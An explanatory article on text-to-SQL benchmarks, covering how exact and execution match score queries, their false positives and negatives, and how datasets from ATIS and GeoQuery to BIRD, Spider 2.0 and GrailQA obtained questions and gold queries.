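# Text-to-SQL and Database Question-Answering Benchmarks as Precedents for Machine-Checkable Evaluation of Language Models

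## What a database benchmark is and how a program marks it

A text-to-SQL benchmark is a standardised test of how well a computer system translates questions in ordinary language into database queries. Each item gives the system, now usually a large language model, a question and a database. The system replies with a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases, and a program marks the reply, so no person needs to read it. Such systems are useful because businesses keep much of their data in databases, and many of the people who need answers from that data cannot write SQL. The problem is older than today's language models, and Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, start their timeline of such benchmarks in 1990.

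The benchmarks also matter to people with no interest in databases. Writing a query is open-ended, since many different queries can be right, but a program can still mark it. Evaluators now want automatic marking for many other language model tasks, and text-to-SQL researchers have had decades to find out where it goes wrong.

### One database and one question

A relational database stores data in tables. Each column of a table holds one kind of value, and each row records one thing or event. The example here is a small racing championship with two tables. The first is `drivers`:

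| id | name | team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Red |
| 2 | Bo | Red |
| 3 | Cy | Blue |
| 4 | Di | Blue |

The second is `results`:

| driver_id | race | points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monaco | 25 |
| 2 | Monaco | 18 |
| 3 | Monaco | 15 |
| 4 | Monaco | 8 |

The schema describes the database's tables, their columns, and the keys that link them. `id` is the primary key of `drivers`, so no two drivers share an id. The column `driver_id` in `results` is a foreign key that refers to `id`, so every value in it must also occur in `drivers`. That link connects the 25 points to Ana. The schema allows any rows that fit the column types and the keys, and a database system can enforce those limits. PostgreSQL, for example, raises an error when a user tries to store a value that breaks a constraint.

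Now take the question "How many drivers scored more than 10 points?" The benchmark pairs it with a gold query, the SQL that it treats as the correct translation:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT driver_id) FROM results WHERE points > 10
```

The `WHERE` part keeps the rows with more than 10 points. `COUNT(DISTINCT driver_id)` then counts the drivers in those rows, each only once. The result, 3, is the gold answer. The comparator is the program that decides whether a system's output matches the gold query or the gold answer.

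In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as a list of triples, each with a question, a gold query and a database. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) uses a stored result as the third item instead of the database. The two forms are equivalent if the database never changes, because anyone can run the gold query to get the result.

### Three candidate queries

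Suppose three systems reply to the question with these queries:

```sql
-- (a)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM drivers
WHERE id IN (SELECT driver_id FROM results WHERE points > 10)

-- (b)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM results WHERE points > 10

-- (c)
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT driver_id) FROM results WHERE points >= 10
```

Candidate (a) counts everyone in the `drivers` table whose id appears among the high scores. Candidate (b) lacks `DISTINCT`, so it counts scores rather than drivers. Candidate (c) uses `>=` instead of `>`, so it also counts any driver with exactly 10 points. All three queries return 3.

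Adding two rows to `results`, (1, Imola, 25) and (4, Imola, 10), gives Ana a second high score and Di a score exactly on the boundary. The gold query and (a) still return 3, but (b) counts Ana twice and (c) counts Di, so both return 4.

| Query | Same text as gold query | Result, Monaco only | Result, Monaco and Imola | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | yes | 3 | 3 | yes |
| (a) subquery | no | 3 | 3 | yes |
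| (b) no `DISTINCT` | no | 3 | 4 | no |
| (c) `>= 10` | no | 3 | 4 | no |

Exact match means marking by comparing the text or structure of the system's query with the gold query. It rejects all three candidates. Execution match means running both queries and comparing their results. On the Monaco data it accepts all three. The share of items that match is the execution accuracy. If R(s, D) stands for the result of running query s on database D, and item i has gold query sᵢ, system query ŝᵢ and database Dᵢ, then over N items

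execution accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[R(ŝᵢ, Dᵢ) = R(sᵢ, Dᵢ)],

where the bracket contributes 1 if the two results are equal and 0 if they differ.

A false negative is a correct query that the program marks wrong, as exact match does with (a). A false positive is an incorrect query that the program marks right, as execution match does with (b) and (c) as long as Monaco is the only race. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) lists false negatives as the typical error of exact match and false positives as the typical error of execution match.

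Both methods approximate semantic equivalence. Two queries are semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every database that the schema allows. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) take this as the ideal standard for marking, but note that equivalence is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can settle it for every pair of queries. They use a test suite, which is a set of databases with one schema, chosen so that wrong queries give a different result from the gold query on at least one of them. Queries with identical text are equivalent, equivalent queries agree on every database in the suite, and queries that agree on the whole suite agree on any single database in it. A strict text comparison therefore gives a lower bound on the share of queries that are equivalent to the gold query, and execution match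 on one database gives an upper bound.

The definition includes the phrase "that the schema allows" because equivalence can depend on the schema. Candidate (a) is equivalent to the gold query only because of the foreign key. If `results` held 12 points for a driver number 9 who is missing from `drivers`, the gold query would count that driver and (a) would not. The foreign key forbids such a row, but SQLite, a widely used database engine, doesn't check foreign keys unless an application turns the checks on. Equivalence can also depend on column types. `points > 10` and `points >= 11` are equivalent if the column holds only whole numbers, but not if a driver can score 10.5.

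### Why evaluators wanted a check without a judge

Ordinary text is hard to mark by machine because people can express the same idea in many ways. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The problem is harder to solve because the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under evaluation. An evaluator can narrow the task until a machine can check it, most often by turning it into multiple choice. The evaluator can also have a model grade the answers, though the model makes its own errors, or have experts grade them, though this is slow and expensive and experts have biases too.

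SQL avoids much of this trouble. The system can write any query, and the database engine runs it and returns a result that a program can compare with the gold query's result. Candidate (a) looks little like the gold query, but both return 3. Biderman and colleagues describe tasks with a practical verifier, a tool that checks correctness directly, as rare.

Writing SQL queries is also a real-world task, unlike most tasks that a program can mark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact comparison with a reference, and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and the paper's example of one is writing a correct SQL query for a given question and database.

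A program can also hold every new system to the same rule on the same items for very little money. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason a benchmark needs a fixed reference answer, even where a working analyst would accept several. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automatic marking more generally, particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but concedes that it cannot meet every objective. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of AI institutes, credits automatic marking with scale and consistency but warns that it encourages evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

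### From a match to a correct answer

All a comparator can establish is that two outputs match. Five conditions must hold before a match supports the claim that the system answered the question correctly, and that it could answer others like it:

1. The question has one meaning.
2. The gold query expresses that meaning.
3. The data separate right queries from wrong ones.
4. The comparator accepts all right outputs and only right outputs.
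5. Success on these items extends to new ones.

The drivers example may not fully meet the condition on meaning, because "scored more than 10 points" could mean in a single race, which is what the gold query tests, or over the season. With only Monaco in the table, both readings give the same answer. When Imola is added, Di has 8 + 10 = 18 points in total, every driver passes on the season reading, and that reading gives 4. A system that added up each driver's points would lose the mark, though many readers would defend its answer.

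Even when a question is clear, the program can mark answers wrongly if the gold query mistranslates it. Suppose the benchmark's annotator had written (b), without `DISTINCT`, as the gold query. Nobody would notice on the Monaco data. On the larger database, the gold answer would become 4, so the program would reject (a), which is right, and accept (c), which is wrong for a different reason. Richer data therefore do not correct a wrong gold query. Published benchmarks do contain such errors. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) documents a question in BIRD, one of the most widely used benchmarks, whose gold query returns the id numbers of trading cards instead of their names. According to Zhou and colleagues, audits of BIRD and the older benchmark Spider have put the share of faulty items anywhere from 7% to over 50%. The audits differed in method and in what they counted as an error, so the range reflects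 the difficulty of auditing more than the quality of any one benchmark.

The two Imola rows repair the condition on the data. To expose (b), the table needs a driver with two high scores, and to expose (c), it needs a score of exactly 10. Real data may contain neither. *The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same error as (b) in an experiment at Google. A system left out a necessary `DISTINCT`, and execution match accepted the query because the database had no duplicate values at the time. *SynSQL* (2026) generates additional databases for existing benchmarks and counts a query as correct only if it matches on both the original and the generated data. On BIRD, this lowered execution accuracy by 6–9%. As long as the gold query stays the same, weak data can only raise a score, because an extra database can reveal a difference between two queries but can never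 remove one.

Comparing results is easy when each is a single number. If the question were *which* drivers scored more than 10 points, the comparator would need rules for the order of the rows and for replies that list ids next to the names. *Both Ends Count!* is lenient about extra columns because a user can often spot one and still judge the result, whereas a missing column makes the result invalid. Some queries have no fixed result, because several database systems now let a query call a language model, for instance to pick out favourable film reviews. In an example from Alrashed and colleagues, the gold query counted 9 favourable reviews, and a system's query, which gave the model a slightly different instruction, counted 11, including the same 9. Both are reasonable translations, but execution match rejects the system's query. In the researchers' small trial of such queries, execution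 match accepted only 36% of the correct ones on one platform and 25% on another.

Conditions 1 to 4 concern one item at a time. Condition 5 concerns what can be concluded from the total, and it can fail even when every mark is right. It can also fail when a query matches the gold answer without demonstrating any ability, as `SELECT 3` does on both versions of the drivers database. Psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers discuss this as construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing under study.

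Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two kinds of validity in tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Outcome validity requires that a positive mark indicates success at the task. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. Their example of a failure is τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests such as changes to airline tickets. Some of the requests are impossible by design, and an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

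A system may earn its marks fairly on one set of databases and still do badly on a schema it has not seen, so its score alone does not show how well it will answer new questions. Dave and colleagues report that many text-to-SQL models perform considerably worse on unfamiliar schemas.

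## How questions and gold answers were obtained, from ATIS to Spider 2.0

A benchmark's makers can start an item with either the question or the query. In question-first construction, people ask what they want to know, and an expert then writes a query for each question. In query-first construction, the makers write, generate or find a query and then phrase it as a question. For instance, they might turn `SELECT name FROM drivers WHERE team = 'Red'` into "Who drives for Red?"

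Whether benchmark makers start from questions or from queries, they risk pairing a question with a gold query that means something different. Makers who start from users' questions have to fit a query to each one, even when its words are vague or the database lacks the answer, so they discard some questions and assign others a meaning by convention. Makers who start from queries know exactly what each one computes and can make sure that together the queries cover the common parts of SQL. But perhaps nobody ever wanted to ask the resulting questions, and their wording tends to follow the query.

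*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) describes small datasets of both kinds. For Academic, the makers listed every query that the Microsoft Academic Search page could express and wrote sentences to match. For Yelp and IMDB, the makers asked for questions from colleagues who knew what type of information each database held but not its schema, so they could not copy column names.

### Questions from users: ATIS and GeoQuery

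The US defence research agency DARPA funded ATIS, the Air Travel Information Service, a shared test for systems that answer spoken questions. Its database was a relational version of the Official Airline Guide. Price's *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* describes how researchers collected questions for the first test, in June 1990. A volunteer spoke to what seemed to be a computer but was actually operated by two people, called wizards after *The Wizard of Oz*. One typed out the speech and the other looked up the answer. The volunteer was given a scenario, such as a business trip to four cities for a client who enjoyed flying on different kinds of aircraft, and chose how to word the questions.

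Hirschman, Bates and colleagues describe a later, larger collection in *Multi-Site Data Collection for a Spoken Language Corpus*. Between May 1991 and February 1992, five sites recorded 10,400 training utterances from 280 speakers, and annotators at the research institute SRI added reference answers for 5,600 of them. The annotators first sorted the utterances by whether they had an answer. They then rewrote the answerable ones in a restricted, English-like form, which a program called NLParse turned into SQL. A second annotator and several programs checked the work, and other programs ran the SQL to produce the gold answers.

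One speaker said "show me flights from Pittsburgh to Boston on september fourth in the morning". The annotators' version was "List morning flights from Pittsburgh and to Boston and flying on 9/4/91", and the gold answer is a set of three flight ids: 138860, 138861 and 138862. In a log from another session, the wizard's tool handled a similar request about a Wednesday morning by running a SQL query for flights from `'PIT'` to `'BOS'` that operated on Wednesdays and satisfied `flight.departure_time <= 1200`.

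The last condition defines "morning" as up to and including noon, and one of the three flights the query returned left at exactly 12:00. The speaker had not said whether noon counted as morning. The participating sites recorded such decisions in a shared document, which also included a rule that a snack counts as a meal.

Of 5,595 annotated training utterances from real users, 43.8% could be answered on their own, 32.2% made sense only after an earlier utterance, and 24.0% had no answer that could be scored. The unscorable share ranged from 11.5% at SRI to 35.9% at Carnegie Mellon University. The sites had recruited different people and given them different equipment. AT&T recruited from local civic organisations and replied only by synthesised speech, while MIT recruited mainly its own students and employees and showed tables on a screen. Hirschman and colleagues knew that such differences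 could change the data greatly, but chose to document them rather than impose one procedure. What users ask therefore depends partly on how the laboratory collects the questions, even when nobody tells users what to say.

Users also leave large parts of a query language unused. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the benchmark of that name, counts 5,280 ATIS questions but only 947 distinct SQL queries. None of those queries sorts its results with `ORDER BY`, and only five use `GROUP BY`, which computes one figure for each group of rows. Travellers looking for a flight seldom ask for totals by airline. A system could therefore do well on ATIS without learning to group or sort.

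GeoQuery applied the same approach on a smaller scale, to typed questions about US geography. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, used sentences paired with executable queries to train a program that translated new sentences. The first 250 questions came from people who filled in a questionnaire. The repository *geoquery src* holds that set and the more common one of 880. The original queries are in a logical notation that runs in the programming language Prolog, and later researchers wrote SQL versions. One question is "What is the capital of the state with the largest population?", with this gold query:

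```prolog
answer(C, (capital(S, C), largest(P, (state(S), population(S, P)))))
```

It finds the state S whose population P is largest and returns that state's capital, C. In the SQL version that Yu and colleagues counted, 877 questions share 247 distinct queries over six tables.

### Answers without queries: WikiTableQuestions

In question-first construction, the main expense is paying experts to write the queries. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) avoided this expense by collecting answers instead of queries. Its dataset, WikiTableQuestions, has 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables, each with at least eight rows and five columns. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote trivia questions about a table. Each worker saw one of 36 prompts, such as a requirement that the question involve calculation,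 to encourage questions that went beyond simple lookups. Other workers then answered the questions from the table. The researchers kept only answers on which at least two workers agreed, which left about 69% of the questions.

One question about a table of Summer Olympics is "How many events were in Athens, Greece?" Its gold answer is 2, and it has no gold query. Workers therefore didn't need to know SQL, and they could ask anything a person could answer from the table alone.

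The drawback is that the gold answer holds only for that table. A test suite cannot help, because there is no gold query to run on its other databases. More than one reading of the question can also give the answer 2. In the rows the paper prints, Greece has hosted the games only in Athens, so a system that counted games in Greece and ignored the city would also return 2.

The same looseness affects training. Pasupat and Liang trained their system on the answers by raising the total probability of all the formal queries that produced the right answer, including any that reached 2 by the wrong method.

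### A program writes the queries: WikiSQL

By 2017 researchers were training neural networks to write SQL, and these needed many more examples than ATIS or GeoQuery could supply. A team at the software company Salesforce turned the process round and had a program produce the queries. Its dataset, WikiSQL, has 80,654 pairs of questions and queries over 24,241 Wikipedia tables. The team built it in these steps:

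1. It took tables from Wikipedia and removed those that were too small or badly formed.
2. A program filled in a fixed query template at random. The template selects one column, optionally with a function such as `COUNT` or `MAX`, and then lists conditions joined by `AND`. Each condition compares a column with a value by `=`, `>` or `<`.
3. The program kept only queries that returned something, and deleted any condition that made no difference to the result.
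4. A second template turned each query into a crude English question.
5. A crowd worker rewrote the crude question in fluent English.
6. Two other workers judged whether the rewritten question meant the same as the crude one. The team discarded a question if both said no, or if it differed too little from the crude version.

One resulting item concerns players whom Canadian Football League (CFL) teams picked in a draft. The question is "How many CFL teams are from York College?", and the gold query, in standard SQL notation, is

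```sql
SELECT COUNT("CFL Team") FROM CFLDraft WHERE College = 'York'
```

Each row of the table holds a player, the player's college and the team that picked the player. Teams do not come from colleges. A fan might ask how many York players the league drafted, or how many different teams drafted one, and the answers would differ if one team had picked two York players. The program put a `COUNT` on a column at random, without regard to meaning, and the worker faithfully reworded the result. The check in the last step could not catch the oddity because it compared the worker's fluent question with the crude one, which had the same oddity.

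Using a template makes it easier to build a large dataset but limits the queries it can include. Yu and colleagues note that WikiSQL queries return a single column from a single table and never use `JOIN`, `GROUP BY` or `ORDER BY`. On the drivers database, no WikiSQL query could find the team with the most points, because that takes a join to connect points to teams, a grouping to add them up and a sort to find the largest. WikiSQL also could not express the gold query for "How many drivers scored more than 10 points?", because its template has no `DISTINCT`.

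### Students write both sides: Spider

Yu and colleagues built Spider in 2018 to combine the difficult queries that WikiSQL lacked with the many databases that ATIS and GeoQuery lacked. It consists of 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases from 138 subject areas. Eleven computer science students at Yale wrote and reviewed everything in about 1,000 hours.

Databases with several linked tables were hard to find. About 70 came from university courses, tutorials, online files and textbooks. Another 40 came from a website that publishes schemas without data, so the team filled them with an online tool and corrected important fields by hand until the contents looked natural. The team built the other 90 by linking related WikiSQL tables with foreign keys. It also replaced abbreviated column names such as `stu_id` with ordinary words.

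Eight of the students then wrote 20 to 50 questions for each database, together with the gold queries. Since the same person wrote both sides, Spider fits neither direction neatly. The students made up their own questions without a template, but they also had a list of SQL features to cover for every database, including joins, grouping, sorting and nested queries, where one query sits inside another. That requirement pulls towards query-first, and it worked. Spider has 1,335 queries with `ORDER BY`, 1,491 with `GROUP BY` and 844 nested ones. A typical harder item is "Which countries in Europe have at least 3 car manufacturers?" Its gold query, with full table names in place of the original's abbreviations, is

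```sql
SELECT countries.country_name
FROM countries
JOIN continents ON countries.continent = continents.cont_id
JOIN car_makers ON countries.country_id = car_makers.country
WHERE continents.continent = 'Europe'
GROUP BY countries.country_name
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 3
```

The query links countries to continents and car makers, keeps the European rows, groups them by country, and returns the countries with three or more car makers.

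A second student reviewed each question and query and checked that the queries for each database covered the required features. Native English speakers then corrected the questions and made sure that each one reflected its query. Some questions were also paraphrased. The most experienced annotator made the final decisions, and a script ran every query.

ATIS sorted its awkward questions after people had asked them, whereas Spider's rules kept annotators from writing such questions. Annotators could not ask for the "most popular" class, since popularity could mean ratings or enrolment, and had to ask instead for the class that the largest number of students were taking. The rules also excluded questions that need knowledge from outside the database. Yu and colleagues give the example of employees who "report to" John, because a system would have to know that this phrase refers to the manager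 column. They accept that real users ask vague questions, but leave those to future work on systems that can ask for clarification.

This was a sensible trade-off for meeting the first of the five conditions, that a question has one meaning. But a large part of the work of querying a real database is finding out which column someone means, and Spider's annotators did much of that work before any system received the question.

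### Questions first again: BIRD

Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, restored much of what Spider had removed. Their benchmark, BIRD, has 12,751 pairs over 95 databases totaling 33.4 GB. A BIRD database averages 549,000 rows, against about 2,000 for Spider. Nearly half of the databases come from a Czech repository for machine-learning research, about a third come from the data-science site Kaggle, and the team built the rest from openly available tables.

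The values in these databases are often dirty. One column stores salaries as text with "US$" and commas, so a query must remove these before calculating an average. Other values are codes, such as the letter C for center in the position column of a basketball database.

Different people wrote the questions and the queries. Eleven native English speakers wrote the questions, using a diagram of each database and a file that explained its columns and values. To qualify, each wrote ten questions for each of three databases, and at least eight per database needed approval from two out of three experts. The query writers were database engineers and students who had answered at least nine of ten test questions correctly. The team paid $0.60 for each valid question and $1 for each query.

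Two query writers then independently wrote a query for each question, a procedure Li and colleagues call double-blind annotation. If both queries returned the same result, experts chose the better one as gold. If the results differed, the writers and experts discussed the item until they agreed. Experts also confirmed that every gold query ran and returned a non-empty result. If a result was empty, they changed the question until it no longer was, so some questions were adjusted to fit the data even though the benchmark started from questions.

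Li and colleagues argue that two skilled people are unlikely to reach the same wrong result on a large database. That is surely right for slips such as typing errors or a forgotten condition, but agreement between two writers is weaker evidence against a shared misunderstanding. If the question is ambiguous, or the file that explains the columns is wrong, both writers can make the same mistake. The check is also an execution match on a single database, so two queries with different meanings can pass if they happen to return the same result there.

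The words of a BIRD question often have no visible link to the data, as in "Among the weekly issuance accounts, how many have a loan of under 200000?" The gold query, again with full table names, is

```sql
SELECT COUNT(loan.account_id)
FROM loan
INNER JOIN account ON loan.account_id = account.account_id
WHERE account.frequency = 'POPLATEK TYDNE' AND loan.amount < 200000
```

The data come from a Czech bank, and the stored value is Czech for "weekly fee". Skill at SQL would not reveal that this is what the question means by "weekly issuance". BIRD therefore supplies external knowledge in a short note, called "evidence", that maps the question's words to the data. Notes can explain stored values, as here, or give synonyms, facts from a profession such as banking, or formulas. By the researchers' count, 70.1% of the questions need an explanation of a stored value.

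On their first attempt at the test questions, before any discussion, the team's own query writers matched the final gold queries 92.96% of the time with the notes and 72.37% without. But the notes also reveal something about the answer. The annotators recorded them alongside the gold queries, and experts corrected any note that was not enough to produce the query. A user with a new question has no one to write such a note, because the writer must already know what form the answer takes.

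Li and colleagues also guarded against systems that had seen the data before. They built 15 databases for the test set and kept its 1,789 items secret, publishing only the training and development items.

### Queries from working code: Spider 2.0

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) returned to query-first construction, but used queries that practitioners had published for a purpose. The benchmark has 632 tasks over 213 databases of the kind that companies run. The databases average 743.5 columns each, compared with 54.2 in BIRD and 27.1 in the first Spider. In two simplified versions that ask only for SQL, the average is just over 800. The databases run on six systems, including Snowflake and Google's BigQuery, each with its own SQL dialect and functions that the others may lack.

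Eight of the paper's authors, all computer scientists skilled in SQL, annotated Spider 2.0. They collected 1,021 long queries from tutorials and forums, along with 157 projects for transforming data in several steps, and kept 547 of the queries and 78 of the projects. To be kept, a query had to contain more than 50 words and symbols and come from a real project or tutorial.

Unlike random queries, published queries may have been in a language model's training data, so the annotators rewrote them. For 84.2% of the examples they changed surface details such as a filter value or the form of the answer, and for 42% they changed what the query computes, for example by merging two related queries. They wrote a question for each new query only after it had run in reasonable time and returned a result.

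In one example, the published query listed popular routes of New York's Citi Bike scheme with the average times by bike and by taxi. The annotators added a condition that the bike be faster. The new question asks which of the 20 most popular routes in 2016 beat the taxi and, among those, which has the longest average ride, and it wants the name of the starting station. The gold query is long, so this outline has comments in place of its two inner queries:

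```sql
WITH top20route AS (
  /* Inner query a: the 20 busiest bike routes of 2015,
     each with its average ride time.
     Inner query b: the average time of 2015 taxi trips
     between each pair of points.
     Join a to b where the start and end coordinates agree,
     after rounding to three decimals. */
)
SELECT start_station_name
FROM top20route
WHERE avg_bike_duration < avg_taxi_duration  -- the bike is faster
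ORDER BY avg_bike_duration DESC LIMIT 1      -- longest average ride
```

The question ends by saying that coordinates are rounded to three decimals, a detail that someone curious about bikes and taxis would not add. It is there because the query rounds, and without it a system that matched the routes in another reasonable way might get a different station. Query-first questions tend to include such instructions, and they need more of them when the query does more. The question and the written plan that accompanies it refer to 2016, but the query as printed selects trips from 2015. If the benchmark's own files contain the same mismatch, a system that does what the question asks will have its answer compared with a gold answer for the wrong year.

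Lei and colleagues recognise that natural wording and precise wording conflict, so they wrote two versions of the questions. In the full benchmark, where a system works as an agent inside a project, the question can be short because files supply the remaining details. For example, one task asks for details of the five longest bike trips in a period, and a separate results file shows which details to return. The two simplified versions of the benchmark have no such files, so their questions include all the necessary details.

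At least three annotators reviewed each question, gold query and marking script. The first reviewers found errors in 45% of the examples. After corrections, the second round found errors in 5%, which the team also fixed. The first figure is striking because specialists wrote the questions with the finished queries in front of them. It suggests that a query can be hard to describe even for someone who knows exactly what it computes.

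### The seven benchmarks compared

The last column of this table gives Lei and colleagues' figures for the average length of a gold query in tokens, which here are roughly words and symbols.

| Benchmark | Starts from | Items | Databases | Questions from | Gold queries from | Query length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | question | 5,600 annotated for training | 1 | volunteers with a trip to plan | SRI annotators | – |
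| GeoQuery | question | 880 | 1 | questionnaire, for the first 250 | researchers | – |
| WikiTableQuestions | question | 22,033 | 2,108 tables | crowd workers | none (crowd workers gave answers) | – |
| WikiSQL | query | 80,654 | 24,241 tables | template, then crowd workers | random generator | 12.2 |
| Spider | both together | 10,181 | 200 | students | students | 18.5 |
| BIRD | question | 12,751 | 95 | native English speakers | engineers and students | 30.9 |
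| Spider 2.0 | query | 632 | 213 | the paper's authors | published code, rewritten | 148.3 |

From WikiSQL to Spider 2.0, gold queries became about twelve times as long, and the number of items fell by a factor of more than a hundred. Much of that fall is due to the expert time each item requires. BIRD cost $97,654, or about $7.66 per item, of which only $2.60 was piece-rate pay for one question and two queries. The rest covered costs such as recruitment, databases and checking. Spider 2.0 needs a specialist at every stage of making a task, and it has only 632 tasks, which makes its scores less precise. If a system solves half the tasks, random variation in which tasks were selected is enough to give a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

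## Generating questions and answers from a schema

Spider 2.0 relied on specialists, but schema-driven generation automates most of the work, as WikiSQL did. Unlike WikiSQL, it can draw on several linked tables. A program uses the schema to find queries that make sense, turns them into questions, and runs them to get the gold answers. Researchers use the method to make training data, to test systems that query a database, and to test how well a language model answers without access to one.

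### The steps on the drivers database

Generators differ in detail, but most of them do the following:

1. Choose a table, or several tables that foreign keys link.
2. Sample a query over them: a column to return, some conditions, and perhaps a function such as `COUNT`. The values in the conditions come from the data.
3. Run the query. Its result is the gold answer.
4. Put the query into words with a template or a language model. People may then reword the question.
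5. Discard the item if the answer is empty, the question is ambiguous or the item is trivial.

Take the drivers database with both races, Monaco and Imola. The program can combine `results` with `drivers` because `driver_id` links them. Suppose it picks `team` as the column to return and takes its conditions from the row that records Cy's 15 points in Monaco:

```sql
SELECT drivers.team
FROM results JOIN drivers ON results.driver_id = drivers.id
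WHERE results.race = 'Monaco' AND results.points = 15
```

The query returns Blue. The template "Which team does the driver who scored [points] points in [race] drive for?" turns the query into a question. The same template yields five more questions from the other five rows of `results`. But every answer is either Red or Blue, so guessing would get about half of them right.

The last step removes faulty questions. "Who scored more than 30 points in Monaco?" has no answer. "How many drivers scored more than 5 points in Monaco?" has the answer 4, but the condition excludes nobody, so a system that ignored it would still be right. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) have experts use a checklist to look for both faults, and for ambiguity, in items that people wrote for BIRD. A program can find both faults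 by running queries, but it can rule out ambiguity only in special cases, mainly where keys guarantee a single interpretation.

### Keys, names and single answers

A functional dependency, written X → Y, holds in a table if any two rows with the same X also have the same Y. Since `id` is the primary key of `drivers`, id → team holds. The question "Which team does driver number 3 drive for?" therefore has at most one answer on any database that the schema allows.

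The foreign key makes two-step questions possible, like the one about Cy's 15 points. The first step uses a race and a score to find a driver, and the second finds the driver's team. For the second step, the foreign key guarantees that the driver exists, and the primary key guarantees that there is only one. The schema provides no such guarantee for the first step. Two drivers who finish outside the points both score 0, so "the driver who scored 0 points in Monaco" could describe either of them. The program has to check that only one row matches the race and the score.

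People also ask about Ana rather than driver number 1, and the schema does not make names unique. If a second Ana joins as `(5, Ana, Blue)`, "Which team does Ana drive for?" has two answers. A generator that built the question from the first Ana's row would store only Red, and the comparator would reject Blue. This query lists the names to avoid:

```sql
SELECT name FROM drivers GROUP BY name HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
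```

Alternatively, the generator can keep both answers or add a detail other than the team that distinguishes the two drivers. But the uniqueness check covers only the current rows, so a sound item becomes ambiguous if the second Ana joins after the benchmark's publication. A dependency that follows from a key holds whatever rows are added later.

### A grammar writes the query and the question together

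*Building a Semantic Parser Overnight* (Wang, Berant and Liang, 2015) describes a way to create training data for databases that nobody has yet asked questions about. A developer first spends about 30 minutes writing a seed lexicon, which gives a short English phrase for each property in the database. A general grammar then combines the phrases, and each of its rules builds part of a formal query along with the matching English. On the drivers database, a rule of the form "[type] whose [property] is [value]" would produce "driver whose team is Red" and the query that finds those drivers.

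Wang and colleagues call such a sentence a canonical utterance. It is clumsy, but it has the same structure as the query. Crowd workers then paraphrase it, so that "article that has the largest publication date" becomes "what is the newest published article?" The workers must understand the sentence but don't need to know the answer, so their task is cheaper than answering questions. The grammar also checks types, which rules out "article that cites 2004", and limits nesting to keep the sentences readable.

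In seven subject areas, ten workers paraphrased each canonical utterance, taking 28 seconds each on average. The researchers merged duplicates and deleted any paraphrase that workers had given for two different canonical utterances, which reduced the 18,032 responses to 12,602 examples. The deletion is an easy test for ambiguity, since a sentence that workers give for two queries probably has two readings. The researchers built an eighth subject area, recipes, in the 24 hours before their submission deadline. Across all eight, their systems answered 59% of the test questions correctly on average.

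The method has two weak points, and the paper measures both. One is that workers can change a question's meaning when they reword it. When the researchers checked 20 examples from each of the seven areas, 17% were inaccurate. For example, a worker had turned "player that has the least number of team" into a question about the lowest jersey number. The query computes the right answer to the canonical utterance, but the benchmark pairs that answer with a different question.

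The other weak point is coverage. The researchers asked workers to write their own questions for a calendar and got 181 usable ones. The grammar could express only 52% of them. Another 20% used relative times, as in "What time is my next meeting?", and 14% were about things the database lacked, such as a meeting's agenda. On the questions that the grammar could express, the trained system scored 46.3%, compared with 74.4% on paraphrased calendar questions. Generated questions therefore overstated the system's accuracy even on the kinds of queries it was built for.

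### Questions from a knowledge graph: GrailQA

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ana, drives for, Red). Its ontology, a kind of schema, lists the classes of things and the relations that can hold between them. *Spider* and its successors give a system the relevant database along with each question. The survey *Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2022) points out that in graph question answering, all questions share one graph, and the system has to find the relevant part itself.

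Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, built GrailQA on Freebase, a public graph with over 45 million entities and 3 billion facts that was no longer receiving updates. Their program walks over the ontology to make a query template from classes, relations and functions, and then fills in entities. A query can have up to four relations and one function, such as a count. One example is

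```lisp
(AND Theater (AND (GE capacity 10000)
                  (JOIN staged_here (JOIN producer Bob_Boyett))))
```

It finds theaters that hold at least 10,000 people and have staged something that Bob Boyett produced.

A graduate student first judged whether a real user might plausibly want what each query computes, and 86.5% of the queries passed. WikiSQL had no such filter and includes an implausible question about football teams "from York College". A student then wrote a canonical question for each query, and a second student checked it. Crowd workers wrote paraphrases until each question had five valid ones. Other workers compared these with the canonical questions, and the researchers discarded 17.4% of the paraphrases.

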